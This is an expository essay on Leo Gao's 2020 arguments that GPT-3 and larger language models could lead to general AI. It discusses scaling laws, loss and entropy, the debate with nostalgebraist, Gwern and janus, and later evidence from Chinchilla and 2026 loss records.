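# Leo Gao's 2020 essays on GPT-3 and language models as a path to AGI

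## How GPT-3 changed Gao's view of larger models

In 2020 Leo Gao, then an independent researcher, published two essays on his blog about GPT-3, a text-predicting program that the company OpenAI had described in May of that year. In *Why GPT-3 Matters*, he took GPT-3 as evidence that programs of its kind keep improving as they get larger. In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, he argued that a good enough text predictor could form the core of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

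In July 2020 Gao, who went by "bmk" online, founded EleutherAI with Connor Leahy and Sid Black as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In an anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) traced the project to an exchange on another server. Leahy had posted about a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible, and Gao replied "this but unironically". The group, at first called LibreAI, published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the start of 2021 and its first models that March. Gao was therefore contributing his own time to the trend towards larger models as well as commenting on it.

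### The basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. An autoregressive model such as GPT-3 gives a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a sampling program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

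p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives real text a higher probability. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in real text, where p is the probability the model gave each token, and lower is better. Some benchmarks instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

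In pretraining, a model only learns to predict text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a particular task. Few-shot prompting involves no further training. The user puts a few solved examples into the model's input and lets it continue the pattern. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction but no examples.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its computing power. For computing power C it has the form L ≈ a · C⁻ᵇ, so each tenfold increase in C shrinks the loss by the same fraction. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that existing kinds of model will develop general ability if they are made large enough and given enough data and computing power. Inferring the hypothesis from the law requires an argument about how a lower loss affects a model's abilities.

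### Gao's doubts in 2019

A few months before GPT-3, Gao was less sure how much larger models would help. His late-2019 essay *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* discussed GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and its imitators. He acknowledged that larger models produced far better text, and thought that better language modelling might be a major step towards general AI. But he suspected that making GPT-2 larger would not fix two of its faults.

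One was repetition. Beam search looks for the text a language model rates most probable by extending several candidate continuations side by side and keeping the most probable ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues found that it produced bland prose that fell into loops. They attributed this to maximizing probability and proposed nucleus sampling, which draws the next token at random after excluding the least probable options. Gao attributed the loops to training instead. He reasoned that a perfect model of English would already give loops the low probability they have in real writing, so its most probable text could not be a loop.

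That doesn't quite follow, because the most probable outcome can look nothing like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, even though that will almost certainly never happen. Similarly, a perfect model's most probable page might be dull. Gao had also tried penalizing repeated phrases as a practical fix, in a beam-search program he wrote for GPT-2. He reported that the results looked acceptable at first glance, but he had little theory to justify the penalty.

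The other fault was exposure bias. In training, a model continues only text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own output. A mistake in that output makes it slightly unlike the training data, so the next token is more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound. Gao admitted that the evidence for this in GPT-2 was anecdotal. He quoted the blogger nostalgebraist, a heavy user of the model, who said its text would fall off a "quality cliff" after a certain point.

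To fix these errors, Gao looked to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results instead of having it imitate examples. The reward can be based on a whole passage the model wrote itself, so the training covers the situation in which the errors arise. Existing reinforcement learning methods were impractical for a model as large as GPT-2. As an intermediate step, Gao suggested tuning a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, which developers later did on a large scale.

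When GPT-3 came out, Gao was so surprised that he dropped everything to read the paper. In the first footnote of *Why GPT-3 Matters*, he wrote that he had expected the race for size to reach a "temporary standstill" while researchers turned to better ways of generating text. The writer Gwern, who set out the case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was also surprised, but more by how well GPT-3 worked than by the decision to build it. Gwern had not expected such an increase in size to escape diminishing returns.

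GPT-3 still had both faults. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that its samples sometimes repeated themselves and lost coherence over long passages. They thought that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising ways forward. On this point they were closer to Gao's 2019 essay than Gao was in 2020, when he did not discuss that part of their paper.

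### What Gao saw in GPT-3

*Why GPT-3 Matters* first appeared on 29 May 2020 as a brief summary of the paper. The surviving text includes later additions, such as a survey of demonstrations people had built with OpenAI's API, the paid service that gave outsiders access to the model.

Gao began with sheer size, and compared the largest autoregressive models of the preceding years:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Context (tokens) |
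|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.11 | 12 | 768 | 512 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 8.3 | 72 | 3,072 | 1,024 |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 | 78 | 4,256 | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 |

Most of the growth came from width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. GPT-3 was nearly three times as wide as Turing-NLG, and because the parameter count grows with the square of the width, this accounts for a factor of about eight. Extra layers account for the rest of the tenfold difference. Gao found little else new in the design, and called GPT-3 "essentially just a downright massive version of GPT-2". Since little else had changed except the training text, which was larger and more varied, scale was the natural explanation for whatever GPT-3 did better.

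Gao acknowledged that GPT-3 did significantly worse than the best fine-tuned models on most benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, Brown and colleagues reported a few-shot score of 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of the eight, WiC, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

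GPT-3 beat earlier results on other tests. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. The result that struck Gao most was on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, where perplexity fell from 35.76 to 20.5, or about 0.8 bits less surprise per word. He mistakenly counted this as a win over fine-tuned systems, but the older figure came from GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument about size, because comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 is the right way to test it.

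Another win Gao listed, on PIQA, looks less certain. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on this test of everyday physical common sense, against a previous best of 79.4%. A bug had left some test material in the training data, and when Brown and colleagues removed the suspect questions, the score dropped by three points, nearly the whole lead. They suspected the removed questions were simply easier, because a much smaller model showed a similar drop, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

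Gao was more impressed by how people could give GPT-3 tasks. Earlier models needed fine-tuning for each new task, but with GPT-3 a user could write an instruction in plain English, perhaps with an example or two, and the same model would write code or summarize a passage for second graders. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Gao estimated that about 15 minutes of trying out prompts could now replace the days or weeks of data preparation and fine-tuning that GPT-2 would have needed.

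Gao wrote that performance on almost all tests kept rising with size across "4 entire orders of magnitude". Brown and colleagues had tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 1,400, which they described as three orders of magnitude. The loss improved smoothly, following a power law with only small deviations for two more orders of magnitude of computing power than earlier work had covered. The average score over 42 benchmarks also improved smoothly, although Brown and colleagues warned against treating it as rigorous. Results on single tasks were much less regular. Accuracy in arithmetic jumped between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest one. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model but the largest was at chance. A reader in 2020 could have used these curves to predict the next model's loss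 fairly well, but could have said little about which new abilities it would have.

Gao's conclusion went much further than this. He wrote that GPT-3 showed a model could someday reach human levels of generalization in language tasks, and that once this was possible it was "only a matter of time until it becomes practical". The curves don't support either claim. They had not flattened at 175 billion parameters, but they may flatten later. Even if they never do, they don't show where human level is, so they can't be used to work out how many further tenfold increases are needed or whether those increases are affordable.

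In Gao's defence, his claim was about language tasks, not intelligence in general, and he attached no date to it. It was a good prediction of where the field would go. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the GPT-3 paper as the point where better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", because simply training a bigger model improved performance on so many practical tasks.

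### A disappointed reader

nostalgebraist, whose remark about the quality cliff Gao had quoted in 2019, read the same paper in the same week and found it annoying. In a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist (2020) agreed with Gao on the central fact, that GPT-3 was a bigger GPT-2, and drew the opposite moral. GPT-2 had already shown what size could do, so doing it again with larger numbers was no fundamental advance. Nor did the few-shot results look much like learning. On SuperGLUE, most of the benefit came with the first example in the prompt, and the curve was fairly flat after that. In the arithmetic tests the prompt contained 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not.

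Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the GPT-2 work had implied a prediction about larger models, which GPT-3 had now confirmed. This seems right to me about the overall trend, and nostalgebraist later partly agreed, taking back a jibe about the paper's dullness and granting that it was valuable to know what happens across so large a jump in size. Neither side argued as well about individual tasks. A commenter called dxu pointed to tests where scores had stayed flat and then risen sharply at the largest size, and suggested that other flat curves might do the same. nostalgebraist thought the same plots showed mostly noise. nostalgebraist also thought the gap to fine-tuned models was unlikely to close on some tasks, including WiC, but another commenter reported that Matt Brockman had since closed half of the WiC gap just by rewording the prompt.

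nostalgebraist made the complaint most sharply a year later in *larger language models may disappoint you*, drafted in July 2021 and published unfinished that November. He questioned what GPT-3's extra parameters had added, since few-shot GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 language model about 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and BERT-Large scored 69.0.

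The comparison is lopsided because BERT-Large had been further trained on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 was given only 32 per task in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. nostalgebraist replied that some of these tasks offer only a few hundred training examples anyway, and that with effort one can get BERT working on 10 to 100. nostalgebraist's main objection, though, was to the method of measurement. Language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation is often not the right answer. A poor score from a prompt may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompt failed to elicit it. nostalgebraist wrote in July that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested or scaling had failed dramatically, and that no one knew which.

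By November, nostalgebraist had partly retracted that in an addendum. It cited a March 2021 paper on P-tuning, a form of prompt tuning in which training finds a good prompt so that no human has to write one. With P-tuning, GPT-type models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. Hand-written prompts had therefore understated what GPT-type models could do, which makes the comparison with BERT much less damaging. This doesn't settle how much GPT-3 had gained from its size, since nostalgebraist knew of no P-tuning results for models that large.

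Experiments with prompts gave similar evidence. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 models translate French into English and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On the larger of two models, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler prompt, with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. With ten examples, the score was 33.4.

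The pseudonymous researcher janus followed up these results by examining the failures of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt. Often the model had not attempted a translation and had instead produced a blank line or more French. When it did attempt one, the quality seemed about as good as with examples. So the examples had mostly served to indicate that the task was translation, which the model could already do competently.

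Translation is only one task, and an easy one for the thesis, since nobody supposes that a model learns French from ten sentence pairs. Brown and colleagues had already said that translation must come from pretraining, while tasks such as unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt. On the smaller of their two models, Reynolds and McDonell found the colon prompt slightly worse than ten examples in OpenAI's format, and they could not rerun the 64-example test that gave OpenAI its best result, 38.3. Still, if the examples often only identify the task, the few-shot curves Gao relied on partly measure how well a model recognizes which task is intended. He had called the ability to infer a task from a few examples a "massive step forward in generalization". The finding strengthens his other observation, that one could simply ask GPT-3 for things in English, because the abilities were there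 before anyone supplied an example.

By 2021 the disagreement had narrowed to how much intelligence would increase with model size. nostalgebraist, who named bmk and Gwern as proponents of the opposing view, accepted that loss would keep falling, and even that a model which captured every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that a feasible increase in size would bring a meaningful increase in intelligence. One more factor of ten might be enough, or the abilities people care about might depend on the last small reduction in loss, a hundred factors of ten away. *Why GPT-3 Matters* doesn't answer this objection, because it treats falling loss as progress without examining what a model has to learn to lower it. Gao took up that question in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, which opens by conceding that GPT-3 is not AGI.

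## The argument that predicting text requires a model of the world

In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, published in August 2020, Gao compared GPT-3 with the chess computer Deep Blue. Both came close to human ability in one domain, and neither looked like a general intelligence. The difference, he thought, lay in what each had to model. A chess program needs to represent only the board, but people write about everything. His argument has four premises:

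1. Text contains information about the whole world.
2. Larger models will keep lowering their loss, possibly until it reaches the Shannon entropy of text, the lowest loss any predictor could achieve.
3. Models learn grammar and style first, because these make the largest difference to the loss. Later gains have to come from logical consistency and knowledge of the world.
4. A user can question the resulting world model in plain language, by describing some events and asking what happens next.

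A world model here means whatever lets a system predict what will happen next in a described situation. Gao summed up the argument as "Predicting text is equivalent to AI" and then sketched an agent that would plan with such a model.

Gao preferred text to images because it expresses complex ideas compactly. He thought a large enough image model could learn the same things but would need many times the resources. But people write the text, and Gao acknowledged in 2021 that turning events into words loses a lot of detail, and that modelling what people think about a phenomenon is much easier than modelling the phenomenon itself.

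### Loss and entropy

Let p(x) be the probability that human writing continues with x at some point in a text, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The expected loss L splits into two parts:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)
= −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]
= H + D

H is the Shannon entropy, the randomness in the writing itself. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that comes from the model's wrong probabilities. Suppose writers finish a sentence with "freezes" 90% of the time and "melts" 10% of the time, while the model gives each word 50%. The model's loss is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are entropy and 0.53 bits are divergence.

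*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model whose loss equals the entropy therefore gives every continuation the probability it has in human writing, so Gao was right that no one could tell such a model's text from a person's.

Even if a model almost matches human writing, the small differences add up over a long text. If D is 0.01 bits per token, a human-written passage of 1,000 tokens contains on average 10 bits of evidence that the model didn't write it. An ideal judge who knew both distributions would favour the human author by about 1,000 to 1. The longer a model's output has to pass as human, the closer the match must be.

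### What the last part of the loss contains

To show why world knowledge comes late, Gao imagined a language model closing its distance to the entropy of text by halves. A Markov chain, which picks each word from the few before it, covers the first half. Grammar, staying on topic and logical consistency then each cover, in turn, half of what remains. That leaves 6.25% of the original distance for any deeper understanding. Gao chose these figures as an illustration and did not measure them.

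Gwern made much the same argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, with rough numbers from watching small models learn to predict text one character at a time. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. Gwern put human performance near 0.7 bits.

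One of Gwern's examples shows that a glaring error can add very little to a model's average loss. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that ignores gender assigns equal probability to "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character. Gwern thought that subtler failures, such as calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

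Older measurements support this argument. Gwern quoted a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues that compared two estimates of the entropy of English. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letters of a text, and from their guesses he estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. By 1996, models that only counted short sequences of characters had reached 1.46 bits. These models had no grasp of meaning, but they came within 0.2 bits of Shannon's upper estimate. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from that gap.

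Successive halvings may require enormous amounts of computing power, however. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, fitted curves to the results of many training runs and found that loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the whole loss would therefore take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible and expected the price to fall steeply over the following two decades.

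### What cherry-picking is worth

People who showed off GPT-3's writing usually generated several samples and kept the best. In a footnote, Gao used this habit to estimate how far the model was from writing that well every time.

Suppose someone keeps one sample in N. Among the kept samples, each acceptable text is N times as probable as it was before, and all other texts have probability zero. Multiplying a probability p by N lowers −log₂ p by log₂ N bits. Spread over a text of L tokens (L here is a length, not the loss), the gain is

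log₂(N) / L bits per token.

Keeping 1 in 8 samples of 100 tokens each provides 3 bits of selection per sample, which is equivalent to improving the loss by 0.03 bits per token. Because that improvement is tiny, much better models seemed close.

In 2021 Gao added that the formula gives only a lower bound. Training doesn't optimize for the qualities a human judge selects for, so a model could gain the same 0.03 bits by memorizing trivia and be no more coherent. Gwern's experience with poems suggests that the bound is very loose. nostalgebraist quoted Gwern's estimate that about 1 GPT-2 poem in 100 was worth keeping, compared with 1 in 5 for GPT-3. For 100-token poems, this twentyfold gain corresponds to about 0.04 bits per token. But GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by 0.8 bits per word on the Penn Treebank, more than ten times as much, even allowing for words that span several tokens. News text and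 poetry aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement was apparently in things Gwern wasn't selecting for.

nostalgebraist also objected that a curation ratio doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. A student who gets half the questions on a maths test wrong has probably not learned half the material. A language model may fail half of them at random, or because of the wording, or because it is imitating a weak student.

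### What a perfect predictor would know

Even a model whose loss matched the entropy of text would reproduce what people write, which is often wrong. If 30% of written answers to a question are wrong, a perfect predictor will also answer wrongly 30% of the time. nostalgebraist described much of the task as predicting which mistakes the current writer would make. Gwern instead stressed that learning the truth helps prediction, since there is one truth and there are many errors. These points are compatible, because a model may need to have learned the right answer to predict an expert, yet still give the wrong one when a prompt reads like a novice's work.

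Gao expected a model whose loss was near the entropy of text to be about as good at world modelling as the average human on the internet. This understates what a perfect predictor would need, because predicting all internet text can require more than human intelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). For example, someone can produce a list of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes together, but a model that sees each product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that this tells us nothing about real models, because there is no reason to think that existing designs can ever predict so well. The same reply applies to Gao's more modest claim, since it too describes a limit that no model had reached.

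The limit also guarantees nothing about situations that people don't write about. The divergence weights each situation by how often it occurs in human text, so one that never occurs contributes nothing, however badly the model handles it. This matters because Gao wanted to ask about the results of plans nobody had tried. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) tested something similar by training models on computer-generated maths problems and then giving them harder ones. Larger models did better on both the familiar and the harder problems, but among models that did equally well on the familiar ones, the larger models had no advantage on the harder ones.

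A plain-language question also may not draw out everything a model knows. janus found that GPT-3 correctly sorted a list of five integers 28% of the time when given a description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but couldn't always use the ability. nostalgebraist suspected that it had no sorting procedure, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials, which together usually gave the right order for a short list of small numbers. On either view, asking GPT-3 what would happen next could be a poor test of what it could predict.

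### Gao's two questions

Gao thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models will develop better world models. He conceded that GPT-3 often failed at world modelling, and that expecting more parameters to fix this was a "massive leap". He divided the problem into whether anyone will build models whose loss gets close enough to the entropy, and how close it must get for the world model to be useful.

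Gao thought models would "most likely" get close to the entropy of language, and called this the main lesson of GPT-3. But GPT-3 had shown only that the loss was still falling, and no one knew how low it could go. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave a very uncertain estimate of 1.7 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), taken from the point where two of its fitted curves contradict each other. Gwern estimated GPT-3's loss at 1.73 nats. Taken literally, these figures would put GPT-3 almost at the entropy already, yet it still made mistakes such as writing a Harry Potter plot summary in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. The two numbers come from different collections of text, so their closeness may mean nothing. Two months after Gao's essay, Henighan and colleagues wrote that even the largest language models gave no meaningful estimate of the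 entropy of language.

A model's loss alone can't settle whether predicting text requires a model of the world. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that when a model predicts a word badly, the loss doesn't show how much of the error a better model could have avoided. Finding out requires asking people how predictable the word was.

Gao wrote that nobody knows how close is close enough. He proposed waiting for models with 1 trillion, 10 trillion and 100 trillion parameters to see whether they showed an "uncanny ability to predict outcomes in the real world". *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* instead used existing results, fitting GPT-3's benchmark scores to its loss. This gives a rough relationship between the two, but it can't show what score a planning agent would need.

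The best evidence that the final part of the loss matters came from image-generating models. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned these models to classify pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size even after the loss in generating images had nearly stopped falling. They suggested that a lot of meaning may lie in the "last few bits". This supports Gao and Gwern's view of what those bits contain, but it also means that a model's loss could get very close to the entropy while the model still lacked much of what they hoped for.

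### Does ability grow fast enough?

Gao's argument also requires that feasible increases in scale add intelligence fast enough to matter. In 2021, nostalgebraist denied this but accepted the rest of the argument. Gao had left the question open when he said that nobody knew how close was close enough.

Gwern had worried about this too. Gwern found the argument from prediction "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, like a magic trick, because it might require more text than exists or absurdly large models. GPT-3's success changed Gwern's mind. Gwern wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was only about a quarter. If GPT-3 really was much more capable than GPT-2, the correction strengthens Gwern's argument, because a smaller drop in loss produced the same gain in capability.

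nostalgebraist doubted that it was so much more capable, and thought that extra size mostly made existing strengths more reliable. One reason lies in the shape of the loss. Raising the probability of the correct word from 1% to 2% saves a full bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% saves 0.03 bits. Training therefore puts extra capacity into whatever the model does worst, and the model gets slightly better at everything at once. A larger model goes longer before it writes something absurd, but the absurdities, nostalgebraist thought, are just as bad when they come.

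In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, janus replied that gradual improvement in single predictions can still produce sudden gains on whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it:

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance that all 100 are |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model with 90% accuracy is useless for such a task, but one with 99% may be good enough to automate it with a few extra tricks. janus had seen this pattern in experiments where models solved maths problems in several steps. Larger models were dramatically better at this, although one-step accuracy rose more smoothly with size.

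nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before, and asked why the quality of ordinary writing improves so smoothly when writing also takes many steps. Part of the answer was that an odd word choice doesn't usually ruin a text. The other part was that writing is easy, so even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. janus's argument applies only where larger models carry the success rate through a "transitional regime", such as the range from 90% to 99.9%. nostalgebraist accepted that this must happen at some size for any task with many steps, and thought it might explain GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic.

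The exchange weakened nostalgebraist's case without refuting it. janus showed that a small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal, but did not show how much larger a model must be to go from 90% to 99% accuracy, which requires cutting errors by a factor of ten. nostalgebraist had also written that arithmetic was the only known case of a sudden jump, but qualified this in November 2021 after learning of preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Of four example tasks, two improved smoothly and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

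### Gao's 2021 restatement

In June 2021 Gao returned to the argument in a post about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He addressed a gap in his earlier essay, which had inferred a world model directly from good prediction, although two models can produce the same text by different means. One might learn only how words go together in Wikipedia articles, while another represents the things the articles describe and the people who write about them.

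Gao argued that with enough varied training data, modelling the world can become a more efficient way to predict text than modelling word patterns. He used "resolution" to mean how finely a body of text distinguishes between possible states of the world. Adding tweets to Wikipedia raises the resolution. A model of word patterns has to learn the tweets almost from scratch, but a model of people can reuse most of what it has already learned. Similarly, a random number generator is enough to predict a list of coin tosses, but simulating the coin may be an easier way to predict a high-definition video of a toss. Gao admitted that this was mostly intuition, with little experimental evidence on either side.

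He then described two ways the scaling laws could end. In the weak capabilities scenario, the loss stops falling before it reaches the entropy, or approaches it too slowly for training to be affordable. A grammatical but false paragraph has a lower loss than a true but ungrammatical one, so a model might use up its capacity on common typos and the name of every town on Earth before it learned to reason. In the strong capabilities scenario, the loss follows the curve down to the entropy, or close enough, at a feasible cost. Gao thought there was a fairly good chance of this, and that the crucial point was perhaps only a few factors of ten away.

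Gao expected the strong scenario to give very little warning. Reasoning would improve slowly while models memorized trivia, perhaps over many orders of magnitude in scale. Once the trivia ran out, reasoning would suddenly improve. Tests of ability would show a major change, but the loss curve probably would not.

Gao's account of the loss implies that reasoning should come late, but not that it should come suddenly. A model can always memorize a more obscure town, and training lowers the loss wherever it can do so most easily. Reasoning would start to improve once that lowered the loss more easily than memorizing the next rare name, and the two could then improve together for a long time. janus's arithmetic gives a better reason to expect a sudden gain, because a slow, steady fall in the error rate per step can take a hundred-step deduction from nearly impossible to fairly reliable.

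## What later models showed about loss and world knowledge

Gao had left open how close a model's loss must get to the entropy of text, and whether anyone would get it that close. He planned to look for answers in models of 1, 10 and 100 trillion parameters, but within two years there was good reason to think that parameter count was the wrong measure to track.

### Parameters and training text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI lab DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with a formula that treats size and data separately:

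L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should correspond to the entropy of text. The second term is the cost of the model's limited size, and the third is the cost of its limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. For GPT-3 and two ways of improving on it, they give:

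| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.251 | 1.95 |
| 175 billion | 15 trillion | 0.061 | 0.084 | 1.84 |

By this estimate, GPT-3's loss was 0.31 nats above the entropy, and four-fifths of that gap came from too little training text. Extra parameters can't reduce that part, so even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would get no lower than 1.94. Training takes roughly 6ND in computing power, so training the 100-trillion-parameter model on the same tokens would take about 570 times as much as GPT-3. The model in the last row would take 50 times as much as GPT-3 and lower the loss three times as far as the 100-trillion-parameter model would.

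These figures are rough because they come from a 2022 fit to DeepMind's training text, not GPT-3's, and 100 trillion parameters is about 6,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants don't describe the reconstructed data well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to more computing power.

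The advice to use more text is better supported. Hoffmann and colleagues also reached it by two other methods that don't rely on the formula, and then tested it. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of computing power, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

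For a tenfold increase in computing power, the 2020 scaling-law paper that Gao cited had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both roughly threefold. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments at each training step, which should shrink as training goes on. The earlier researchers had used one schedule for runs of every length, so models stopped early performed worse than they could have, and the value of extra text was hard to see.

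This made Gao's sequence of models very expensive to build well. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should have about 21 trillion training tokens, and one with 10 trillion should have 216 trillion, over 700 times as many as GPT-3 used. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, therefore predicted that growth in parameters would halt. Gwern expected PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token.

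Models did pass a trillion parameters, but as mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Models with several trillion parameters became practical to run only in late 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers deliberately train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to use afterwards. The leading American labs no longer publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how far along Gao's sequence those models are.

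### The loss record up to 2026

Labs also rarely publish their losses, but in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents this record and argues that most methods in modern AI are ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is close to what Gao had argued six years earlier.

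*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year at the first rate and 17% a year at the second.

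In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had therefore come almost entirely from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Someone who looked only at the loss in those years could have concluded that Gao's weak scenario had arrived.

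The sudden drop in 2026 has several possible explanations. Pachocki acknowledged that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up by applying two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain the timing without any new source of progress, and gw thought METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

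The evidence on Gao's first question is encouraging but incomplete. The loss was still falling in 2026, so pretraining had not reached a floor. In December, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see it plotted against computing power, which a test of the scaling laws would require. No one knows the entropy of OpenAI's code either, so the chart can't show how much further the loss could fall.

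### How much a lower loss is worth

Gao's second question, how close is close enough, has no numerical answer even in retrospect. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

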